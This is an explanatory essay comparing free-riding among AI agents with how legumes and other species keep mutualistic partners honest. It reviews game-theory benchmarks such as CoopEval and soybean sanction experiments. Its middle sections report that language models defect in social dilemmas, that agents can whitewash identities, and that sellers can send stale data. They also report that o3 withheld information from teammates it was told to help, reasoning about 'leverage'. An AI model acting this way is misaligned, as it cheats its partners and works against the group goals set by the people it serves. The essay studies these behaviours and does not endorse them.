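# Keeping cooperation stable among AI agents: what partnerships between species show

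## What is free-riding among AI agents, and why compare it with partnerships between species?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps; most current ones run on large language models. Many agents now deal with others built by different companies and serving different users. An agent free-rides when it benefits from what other agents contribute but contributes less than its share. Biologists study the same problem in mutualisms, relationships between two species that benefit both, such as the one between a bean plant and the bacteria in its roots. Either partner could take without giving, yet many mutualisms last. The reason for the comparison is to learn whether what keeps mutualisms stable would also work among AI agents.

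Suppose three travel companies each run an agent that books hotels, and the three agents share a table of room prices. Each agent uses part of its computing budget to check prices, adds what it finds, and reads the whole table. Then one agent stops checking but keeps reading. The table still gets two-thirds of its entries, so that agent's bookings get only somewhat worse, and it saves all the computing it used for checks. The other two do as much checking as before but get fewer prices in return, and either of them would also save computing by stopping.

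Agents that buy and sell can cheat more directly. A buyer can take an answer and let the payment fail, and a seller can take the payment and send last week's data. Such trade already exists on a small scale. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace where agents hire and pay one another (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026), and Mastercard launched a service for payments between agents (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million payments in 30 days over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a single request on the web. These payments totaled about $639,000, or between five and six cents each. Where payments failed, developers typically changed their software to withhold the service until the money arrived. That protects sellers,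 but buyers can still receive stale data.

Counts of registered agents make the trade among them look much larger than it is. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a set of public blockchain registries where agents from different organisations can look one another up before dealing. On the three networks studied, only 3%, 4% and 15% of registered agents had a valid registration file and at least one service that responded.

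### The public goods game

The hotel table is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting (the game theorist's word for not cooperating), yet all do better if all cooperate. Its standard model is the public goods game. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* of it into a common pool. The pool multiplies everything in it by a factor *r* and pays out equal shares to all players, contributors or not. Player *i* therefore ends up with

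payoffᵢ = e − cᵢ + (r/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ), where 1 < r < n.

The two limits on *r* create the dilemma. A player who puts in one unit gets back only *r/n* of it, which is less than one because *r* is smaller than *n*, so contributing is a loss whatever the others do. The group as a whole gets back *r*, which is more than one, so every withheld unit makes the group poorer. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of arrangements that might make language models cooperate, use three players and a factor of 1.5. With an endowment of 1, which each player either contributes or keeps, the payoffs are these:

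| Players who defect | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | – | 1 |

A lone defector gets 2 instead of 1.5, and the two who still contribute drop to 1, which is what they would have had with no pool. Either can then raise its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by defecting too. Once all three have defected, everyone has 1, and nobody can improve on that alone. Larger groups strengthen the incentive to defect if *r* stays the same. With 30 players and a factor of 1.5, a contributor gets back a twentieth of what it puts in.

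The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of trade between two parties. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Recent language models consistently defect when they play such games once, with no further arrangement in place.

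### Why partnerships between species

Families and human societies are more familiar models of cooperation, but both rest on supports that agents with different owners mostly lack. An animal that helps a relative helps copies of its own genes, and human traders have contracts and courts to enforce them. In *Biological trade and markets* (2016), Hammerstein and Noë point out that no other species has such institutions, so trade between species has to be self-stabilising, meaning that each partner's own interest must keep it to its side. The partners in a mutualism are unrelated, have no common language, and trade because they need different things. For example, soil bacteria called rhizobia can turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use, and the plant can supply the carbohydrates that the bacteria need.

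AI agents resemble partner species only partly, since agents share a language and their owners can sue each other. But suing over a five-cent payment makes no sense, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial from December 2025 in which Claude agents bargained for 69 of the company's employees and struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, with no human involved until the people met to swap the goods. The agents were all Claude models, so they were not unrelated as partner species are. The employees also delivered the goods to their colleagues themselves, which gave the agents little opportunity to cheat.

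Mutualisms are more useful for comparison when one side could gain by cheating and something stops it. Bullhorn acacias and the ants that defend them are a less useful case. The trees feed and house the ants, and over time each side has become dependent on the other. The ants can no longer digest sucrose, which the tree's nectar almost entirely lacks, and the tree no longer makes the alkaloids that protect other acacias' leaves. Hammerstein and Noë argue that cheating is hardly a problem when partners have so much common interest. An AI agent that buys data by the request can change its supplier from one minute to the next, and so far nothing ties it to a partner that tightly.

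### What can stop a cheater

Biologists and game theorists use overlapping words for the things that stop cheaters, and several of the differences matter for AI agents.

A *sanction* cuts support to a poorly performing partner, which immediately saves resources for the party imposing it. Soybean plants, for example, reduce the supply to parts of their roots where the bacteria provide no nitrogen. A buyer that stops paying for a useless data feed also imposes a sanction. *Punishment* harms a cheater but immediately uses up some of the punisher's resources, which the punisher recovers only if the cheater later behaves better. A reef fish that chases a cleaner fish that bit it, for instance, spends time and energy doing so.

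Punishing a cheater leaves the punisher worse off at first, so agents are tempted to leave it to others. A *second-order free-rider* cooperates but does not help punish cheaters. A player who cooperates with everyone, including known defectors, is one example. Sanctions in the biologist's sense largely avoid this problem because whoever imposes them benefits immediately. Game experiments, however, often use "sanctions" for what is really punishment, such as giving up a point to take three from another player. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses the word even more broadly, for any loss that someone imposes on a misaligned AI system, including the loss of customers who leave. A result about "sanctions" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who bears the burden of imposing them.

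*Partner choice* means selecting, avoiding or leaving partners based on how well they serve. The Hawaiian bobtail squid carries luminous bacteria in an organ on its underside, and their light hides its silhouette from animals below. A young squid lets in only a few bacteria, which must get past antibacterial defences that the luminous species withstands better than others do. The squid then expels 90–95% of the population every day. It also gets rid of bacteria that don't produce light, though biologists do not fully understand how. Usage of this term also varies, and Hammerstein and Noë count sanctions as one form of partner choice.

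*Partner fidelity feedback* is the automatic return of a benefit or harm to the party that caused it, without any response that evolved to deter cheating. Yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay their eggs in them, and the larvae eat some of the seeds. If a moth lays too many eggs in a flower, the plant drops the flower and the eggs are lost. Hammerstein and Noë think it likely that yuccas already had a general mechanism for dropping damaged flowers, and that its effect on moths that lay too many eggs began as a by-product. If so, the moth's loss was at first only partner fidelity feedback. The nearest equivalent among AI agents would be an agent that overloads a server it depends on and so gets slower answers.

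The remaining two terms come from game theory. *Direct reciprocity* is cooperating because the same partner may repay you later, and *indirect reciprocity* is cooperating because others will learn how you behaved. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* illustrates the first with a supplier who delivers reliably to keep a long-term buyer, and the second with an online marketplace where new buyers read a seller's ratings. Ratings work only while they stay attached to the seller. An agent that drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one is *whitewashing*, which software can do far more easily than a shopkeeper can.

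### From reciprocity to markets

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that animals could evolve reciprocity, helping non-relatives who would return the help later. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton modeled this as a prisoner's dilemma repeated between the same two players. The payoffs above show why repetition can help. Suppose that a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player who defects gains 1 now, by getting 3 instead of 2, but loses 1 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 2. If the chance of a further round is always at least one half, the expected total loss is at least as large as the gain, so defecting brings no net gain.

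The argument is sound, but biologists have found few animals that clearly behave this way. Hammerstein and Noë list the best-known candidates, including blood-sharing vampire bats and male baboons that form coalitions, and note that later work cast doubt on each, though some more promising cases have since appeared. They attribute the problem to the model, which pairs two players and lets neither switch partners. In 1991 J. J. Bull and W. R. Rice drew attention to a different mechanism, proposing that fig trees abort figs in which the pollinating wasps have used too many of the plant's ovaries for their own young. The tree would then in effect choose which wasps' offspring survive.

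Noë and Hammerstein turned partner choice into a theory of biological markets in 1994. If organisms can choose among traders, the traders compete, and what each side gets depends partly on how many others offer the same thing. In an experiment with wild vervet monkeys, researchers enabled one low-ranking female to provide food to her group, and she received more grooming in return. When they enabled a second female to do the same, the benefit fell significantly. Hammerstein and Noë report that evidence for market models has grown steadily, while there is still little support for pure repeated games. They may be partial, since they founded the market theory, but they don't present it as a replacement for repeated games. Being deserted affects a partner in much the same way as being defected against.

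This history matters for AI agents because much of the experimental work on them builds on the older line of research. None of the four arrangements in *CoopEval* (repeated play, reputation, delegation to a mediator, and contracts) lets a player refuse or leave a partner.

### Hosts, suppliers and agents

In a mutualism, the *host* is the larger partner and the *symbiont* is the smaller one, which lives in or on it. Throughout this comparison, a host plant, or a client fish that comes to be cleaned, stands for an agent or platform that receives a service. The root bacterium or cleaner fish stands for an agent that supplies one. Nitrogen and cleaning correspond to data, computing or finished work, and the food the supplier gets in return corresponds to payment and further orders.

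The hotel table doesn't fit this scheme on its own, because its three agents are equals and none is host to the others. It does fit if a platform runs the table and can shut out any agent that has stopped adding prices. Similarly, the bacteria in a bean plant are players in a public goods game, because nitrogen from any part of the roots feeds the whole plant and so indirectly all the bacteria. The plant can change that game because it controls the supply to each part of the roots separately. According to Mohseni, partner choice and sanctions both require leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side needs. A buyer who places one order in ten thousand, for example, has very little leverage.

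The comparison is weaker for how populations change over time. Bacteria that receive less food leave fewer descendants, but AI agents do not reproduce. When an agent loses a customer, its owner may retire it, retrain it or do nothing. Game theorists often model such changes with *replicator dynamics*, in which types that earn more than average become more common, but whether real owners choose agents in that way has to be tested.

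Very little research applies the biology of mutualism directly to AI agents. Mohseni uses it to ask whether humans and AI systems will continue to benefit each other as AI grows more capable. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, draws on biological markets to model mathematically how humans and AI live together under governance. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also relates its framework to mutualism theory. In all three, the partners are humans and AI systems. The closest work on cooperation between artificial agents seems to be *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which simulates simple learning agents on a grid. Agents that stay put and agents that copy their most successful neighbour form cooperating clusters, which better resist wandering agents that mostly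 defect. The paper calls the relationship between the first two types symbiotic, but the agents trade no services and do not run on language models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from two sets of experiments that were not designed to be compared, one on plants and fish and the other on language models playing games.

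## Do AI agents free-ride, and which arrangements stop them?

When recent language models play a social dilemma once, for points, they free-ride almost every time. Some arrangements prevent most of this free-riding, while others barely help. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence. It tests the same models in the same games and changes only the surrounding rules.

They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without reasoning (working through a problem in text before answering). All six date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have appeared since. The models played one another in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions.

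Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, with the payoffs given above. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by going just below the other, so sellers who could each have had 5 end up with 2 each. In the fourth, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. But the second can get 20 by keeping everything, so the first does better not to invest, and both end up with 4.

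The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its own total points. They avoided the word "cooperate" by labelling the actions A0, A1 and so on, although in one published example Gemini still recognised the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average score was 0.072 with no arrangement to stop free-riding. The recent models defected in nearly every game, most often 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and even it free-rode in roughly 80% of public goods games.

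### How the four arrangements work

Under *repetition*, the same agents keep playing one another. Each round has a fixed chance, δ, of being followed by another, and each agent sees what the others did in the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a permanent switch to defection, described earlier, deters cheating once δ reaches 0.5. The study used 0.8, so under that threat an agent can expect 2/(1 − δ) = 10 points if it always cooperates and 3 + δ/(1 − δ) = 7 if it defects at once. Retaliation still deters cheating when agents remember only three rounds, because a defector gains 1 point and then loses 1.95 on average over three rounds of retaliation. In the trust game, the second player gains 10 points by cheating once and then loses 6 a round, so δ has to be higher, at least 0.625.

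Under *Reputation*, each agent gets a new partner at random every round and sees a record of that partner's recent games. A fuller version also shows the earlier records of the partner's former partners, and of their partners in turn. In principle, an agent needs these earlier records to tell whether its partner defected against a known cheater, which helps to enforce cooperation, or cheated an honest partner.

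*Mediation* lets an agent hand its decision to a third party whose rules everyone knows in advance. The agents design this mediator themselves:

1. Each agent proposes a mediator, in the form of a list that gives the action it will play if one player delegates, if two do, and so on. The mediator plays the same action for everyone who delegates.
2. Each agent looks at all the proposals and approves as many as it likes. The one with the most approvals wins, and chance breaks ties.
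3. Each agent either delegates to the winning mediator or plays for itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for the delegator if only one does. An agent whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects for the partner. A mediator that cooperated even for a lone delegator would leave that player with 0 against a defector.

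*Contracts* add payments between players. The agents propose and vote as before, but each proposal now states how much a player receives from the others, or pays them, for each action. The winning contract takes effect only if every agent then chooses to sign it. Suppose the contract makes anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma pay the other player 2 points. A lone defector keeps only 1 of its 3 points, and its partner ends up with 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each has 1. If both cooperate, nobody pays and each has 2. Cooperating now brings 2 points and defecting brings 1, whatever the partner does, so the dilemma is gone.

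### How well each one worked

The table gives the average scores of the six models. The last column shows what happens after higher-earning models have spread, a test described below.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | All four games | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.321 | – |
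| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Repeating the game worked much better with two players than with three. A likely reason is that an agent in a pair can punish the partner that cheated without hurting anyone else. In a three-player public goods game, it can only stop contributing, which hurts the other contributor as much as the free-rider. The hotel agents that share a price table would have the same problem.

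Contracts did best largely because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as profitable as defecting, whatever the others did. Once a contract won the vote, all the agents usually signed it. Mediation did worse because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator.

Even when the average score under contracts is high, the points can be split unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everybody defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than each player gets when everybody cooperates. These figures varied widely between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also remark that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

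Reputation did worst, and the fuller record made the results even worse. Agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. If that pattern held in a real market, an agent that replaced its identity to escape a bad record would earn more trust than one with an honest history. The pattern may partly reflect timing, since agents lacked a record only in the first round.

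In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler reputation record, agents averaged 1.54 points when the chance of another round was 0.7 but only 1.32 when it was 0.9. A longer future should make a good reputation more valuable, so the agents probably weren't weighing future rounds as the theory assumes. Tewolde suggests they may have struggled because they had no way to agree on which past behaviour should count as good. He also warns that the study tried only one or two versions of each arrangement, and that others could change the ranking.

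### What the theorem guarantees

The gaps between the arrangements are surprising because in theory all of them can support full cooperation. The theory rests on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a game with several stages, a *subgame perfect* equilibrium must also meet this condition from every point that play could reach, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

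*CoopEval* proves a theorem about any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With mediation or contracts, the players can reach the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition, or with reputation based on the full record, if another round is likely enough. For the simpler kind of reputation, the paper proves only that they can reach those payoffs in a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker result.

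In each proof, everyone plays the better outcome until somebody departs from it, and then everyone falls back on the old equilibrium. Under repetition, this is the permanent switch to defection worked out above. Under reputation, each agent starts out "good" and becomes "bad" by defecting against good partners, but defecting against a bad partner doesn't harm its standing. The mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates to it. Under the contract, each player who cooperates collects a large sum from every other player, and these sums cancel when everyone cooperates.

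Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all these arrangements. If all the others will defect whatever happens, an agent that cooperates now gains no cooperation later. If the others will reject every contract, an agent's signature has no effect, and it still does best to defect. The theorem therefore shows that agents can sustain cooperation once they expect it of one another, but not how they come to expect it, which is where contracts and reputation differed so much in practice.

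### What happens when better-earning models spread

An average over six models treats each as equally common, but users may drop a model that earns little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics. They began with equal shares of each model in the population, calculated what each earned against the current mix, increased the shares of those that earned more, and repeated this 1,000 times. Without any arrangement, the process eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose to almost 1. They could not run the test for reputation because partners change every round, so there is no fixed table of what each model earns against each of the others.

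The rise is encouraging because it means cooperating was the profitable choice under these rules. Doing well in a mixed group did not guarantee survival. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest earnings and finished with the second-lowest.

But the simulation assumes that users steadily switch to whichever model earns more and care about nothing else. It also assumes that each model keeps behaving as it did in the recorded games, and that models meet at random. The list of models is fixed, so nobody can introduce an agent designed to exploit the cooperators.

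### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning often makes language models more likely to free-ride. In their public goods game, four players each decided once whether to contribute to a pool that doubled the money. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so in only 20. When the researchers made GPT-4o work through five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials, but its reasoning version did so in only 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contributions fell only slightly with reasoning, from 99 to 93.

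GPT-4o and o1 also played together for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. GPT-4o then cooperated less and less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. After ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. The reasoning model, o1, was also less willing to give up something of its own to punish a player who had treated a third party badly. It did so in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. It therefore tended towards second-order free-riding as well, although this result did not hold in every model family.

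In *CoopEval*, however, recent models defected with or without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's public goods game but only about 20% of the time in *CoopEval*'s. The incentives are unlikely to explain the gap, since a contributor got back half of each unit in both games. But *CoopEval* asked GPT-4o to think step by step, which by itself made the model much less cooperative in Li and Shirado's experiment. The wording of the instructions may explain some of the remaining difference.

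### Are the agents only following instructions?

Defecting is the right choice for an agent told to maximise its own points in a single round. The score of 0.072 might therefore be evidence that the models can follow instructions, but little evidence of how they behave without that instruction.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested the effect of the instruction directly. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and can pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, every player loses its savings with a certain probability. When that probability is zero, paying in is pure waste. The table shows how much each player paid in that case, first with a prompt that stated no goal and then with one saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

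| Model | No goal stated | Only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Removing moral language without stating a goal changed little, so most of the difference came from stating a goal, which supports the objection. But the money in the middle column helped nobody, so it is poor evidence of generosity and looks more like a habit of paying an equal share. Some models also withheld money their group needed without being told to be selfish. When a group entered the last round needing one more equal payment from each member to reach its target, Qwen paid nothing 92% of the time. Five copies of Gemini with one copy of Qwen reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while six copies of Gemini always reached it.

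Smaller changes in wording also affect cooperation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the players' persona descriptions in a prompt lowered cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 76 percentage points. Moralised instructions raised cooperation, with the payoffs unchanged. In *SODE* (2026), a prompt that drew attention to the long run made a reasoning model cooperate more and start defecting later. A single cooperation rate therefore can't show how cooperative a model is in general.

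Owners may not keep telling their agents to cooperate if selfish agents earn more. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, and tested the strategies against every possible history of a short game. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers then simulated users who copied whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. In groups of four, 40% of users still chose the collective attitude at the end, but in groups of 64 only 11% did. Total earnings in the larger groups fell to 4% of the way from the worst possible result to the best.

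Agents told to cooperate can also fail to do so when they aren't competing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ten agents in a setting closer to office work, where they needed information that others held. Agents lost nothing by sending it, and the instructions told all of them to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have achieved, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79%.

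To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached 15%. In its private reasoning, o3 often mentioned bargaining chips and leverage, although there was nothing to bargain for. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled its output. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave better, but a selfish instruction clearly did not cause the failure in this case.

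Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine models with human volunteers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between neighbours on a network. Cooperation varied greatly from model to model. The model closest to the human results cooperated 24–36% of the time, depending on the network, and the volunteers did so 29–41% of the time.

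The objection is therefore right about the baseline, since the near-total defection in *CoopEval* was largely due to its instructions. It applies less to the comparison between arrangements, because every agent had the same goal throughout and cooperated far more under some rules than under others. A selfish goal is also a reasonable assumption for agents that trade on behalf of competing owners.

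### What the benchmark leaves out

*CoopEval* assumes that enforcement works. Its contracts pay out automatically, its mediators do exactly what they promised, and every agent sees accurately what the others did. In practice, a buyer who receives stale data may not notice, and if nobody detects the breach, the contract cannot penalise the seller.

Writing a good contract is also harder outside such simple games. In one highly random environment in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), only 3 of 9 pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that contracts improved results in a trading task on a board, and that contracts that could be turned into formal programs worked best. Payment for a delivered file is easier to write as a program than a promise of good advice.

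The benchmark also assigns all partners. Tewolde and colleagues mention games in which players may leave a partner, but only as related work. An agent in the benchmark cannot give up some of its own points to take points from a cheater, as language models could in other experiments. A contract can impose a fine, but only on players who agreed to it beforehand. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adds sanctions, changes in who deals with whom, governance and a judicial mechanism to a simulated marketplace.

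These omissions matter here because biologists have studied partner choice, sanctions and punishment more closely than any other controls. *CoopEval* has no equivalent of a soybean plant that cuts the supply to one unproductive part of its roots, or of a reef fish that chases the cleaner that bit it.

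## How do legumes keep bacteria supplying nitrogen?

Legumes, the plant family that includes peas, beans, soybeans and clover, keep their bacteria supplying nitrogen mostly by withholding resources from those that supply too little. The bacteria, called rhizobia, live in small growths on the roots called nodules, and a plant can starve one nodule while the next one keeps growing. The best evidence comes from soybeans and peas, though experiments have given conflicting results about what happens when bacteria that supply enough nitrogen share a nodule with bacteria that don't.

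### From the soil into the root and back

The trade starts when legume roots release compounds called flavonoids, and compatible rhizobia respond with chemical signals that make a root hair curl and trap them. The bacteria then enter the root, and a nodule forms around them. A single bacterium can have many millions of descendants in the nodule within a few weeks.

Many of these bacteria move into the plant's cells and become bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen (turns nitrogen gas into ammonia). The plant sends sugar down from its leaves and converts it into small organic acids, which the bacteroids burn for energy. The enzyme nitrogenase uses that energy to make ammonia, which the plant builds into amino acids. Eventually the nodule breaks down and the surviving bacteria return to the soil. The bacteria benefit because far more of them can leave the nodule than entered it.

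Which bacteria survive depends on the species of plant. In the small legume *Lotus japonicus*, bacteroids, the form of the bacteria that fixes nitrogen, can go back to living in the soil (Quides, Stomackin and colleagues, 2017, *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti*), as they can in soybeans. In peas, bacteroids swell, lose the ability to reproduce and die with the nodule, so the only bacteria that leave descendants are those that never became bacteroids and therefore never fixed nitrogen.

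Peas can't keep cheating bacteria out at the start. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) made pairs of strains that differed only in whether they could fix nitrogen, and the plants did not discriminate between them before nodules formed. *Lotus* may do better. When Quides and colleagues gave it equal numbers of a good strain and a mediocre one, the good strain turned up in 13 of 16 nodules after four weeks. But bacteria fix no nitrogen at the time of infection, so the researchers suspect that the plants had aborted some poor nodules before the count.

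### Why helping the plant is not enough

Several strains of rhizobia usually share one plant, so they face the public goods problem described earlier. Fixing nitrogen uses carbon that a strain could have used to grow. In 2002 the biologist Stuart West and colleagues modelled these conditions and found two rewards too weak to favour much fixation. One is a healthier plant, which has more food for all its bacteria. The other is the food that leaks from the roots to a strain's relatives in the nearby soil.

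A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose the bacteria in a nodule spend a fraction *x* of their carbon on fixing nitrogen and the rest on their own growth. Nitrogen helps the plant grow, so suppose that each nodule receives 1 + 4*x̄* units of carbon, where *x̄* is the average of *x* over all the plant's nodules. The number of descendants a nodule produces is then proportional to

(1 − x) × (1 + 4x̄).

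If no nodule fixes nitrogen, each scores 1. If every nodule spends three-eighths of its carbon on fixing nitrogen, each scores 1.56, the highest score they can all reach. If the strain in one nodule out of a hundred then stops fixing, the plant's carbon supply barely falls, so that nodule scores about 2.5 and the others 1.55. Where no strain yet fixes nitrogen, a strain gains by starting only if it occupies more than a quarter of the nodules.

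Sanctions change the result. Suppose the plant distributes a fraction *s* of its carbon in proportion to what each nodule fixes, and shares out the rest equally. Each nodule's supply is then multiplied by

(1 − s) + s × x/x̄.

If *s* is 1, a nodule that fixes no nitrogen gets no carbon. When the plant has many nodules, the bacteria settle at *x* = *s*/(1 + *s*), where no nodule could do better by fixing a little more or less. With *s* = 1, they spend half their carbon on fixing nitrogen, which is more than the three-eighths that suited them best as a group, because the nodules now compete with one another for carbon.

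So far we have assumed that each nodule holds only one strain. If several strains share a nodule, the nitrogen that one fixes brings more carbon to all of them, but only that strain uses up carbon to fix it. Let *r* be the share of the nodule's bacteria that belong to a given strain, a simple measure of how closely related the bacteria are. The share of their carbon that the bacteria use to fix nitrogen is then stable at *rs*/(1 + *rs*). The table shows this share.

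| Carbon the plant distributes by output | One strain per nodule | Two equal strains | Ten equal strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Half | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sanctions on whole nodules therefore work well only when the bacteria inside each one are close relatives. Relatedness matters even more in peas, because a pea bacteroid has no descendants, and natural selection can favour its fixing nitrogen only through the benefit to relatives in the same nodule that do reproduce. Most nodules seem to contain close relatives, but not all do. In Quides and colleagues' greenhouse experiment, where each plant received two strains, 19 of the 97 nodules examined held both. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that mixed nodules are common in lupines growing in the field.

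### Soybeans without nitrogen

In 2003 Toby Kiers, Ford Denison, West and another colleague tested whether soybeans impose sanctions. They used an ordinary strain of bacteria rather than a cheating one, and kept it from fixing much nitrogen by replacing the air around the roots (about four-fifths nitrogen) with a mixture of argon and oxygen. Only traces of nitrogen remained, and the team estimated that fixation fell to about 1% of its normal rate.

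They did this at three scales. First they compared whole plants in argon with whole plants in air. Then they divided the roots of 12 plants between two chambers, one with argon and one with air. Finally they enclosed two nodules of equal size on the same plant in separate small chambers for ten days. The whole-plant test would prove little by itself, because a plant with no nitrogen is in poor condition and has less to give any nodule. In the other two tests, the same plant supplied both the nodules in argon and the nodules in air.

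At every scale, the bacteria multiplied more when they could fix nitrogen. Preventing fixation cut their reproduction by about half. Fewer of the non-fixing bacteria escaped into the surrounding sand or water, and they also survived less well during five months in sand. They were very unlikely to have been short of nitrogen for their own growth, since even 1% of normal fixation would have let them quadruple in ten days.

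The plants appeared to do this by restricting oxygen, which the bacteria need to burn their food. A barrier controls how much oxygen enters each nodule. Within 48 hours, the barriers around the argon nodules let less through, and the oxygen level inside fell. If the plant had mainly cut the food supply, the bacteria would have used less oxygen and the level would have risen.

### Did the argon bacteria behave like real cheaters?

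A true cheater saves the energy it would have used to fix nitrogen. Bacteria in argon save little or none of it, because nitrogenase keeps running without nitrogen and uses energy to make hydrogen gas instead. Kiers and her colleagues measured the hydrogen to confirm that fixation had stopped. The bacteria therefore used about as much energy as cooperators, while the plant responded as if they had cheated. The 50% loss measures the plant's response fairly well, but it probably overstates how badly a real cheater would do.

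Mutants that lack a working nitrogenase are closer to real cheaters, but the results with them are less clear. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026) reports more reproductive bacteria in non-fixing nodules than in normal ones after 28 days. However, these bacteria were much smaller, which is a sign of starvation, and earlier work on peas found that the population in sanctioned nodules collapses by day 56. Researchers who only counted bacteria and stopped after a month could have concluded that cheating benefits the bacteria.

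*Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* found no sanctions in soybeans. The plants received both a normal strain and a mutant with no nitrogenase activity, and the study compared how many bacteria of each strain were still viable in the nodules. The timing of the count might explain the result, but soybeans might also control real cheaters less well than the argon experiment suggests.

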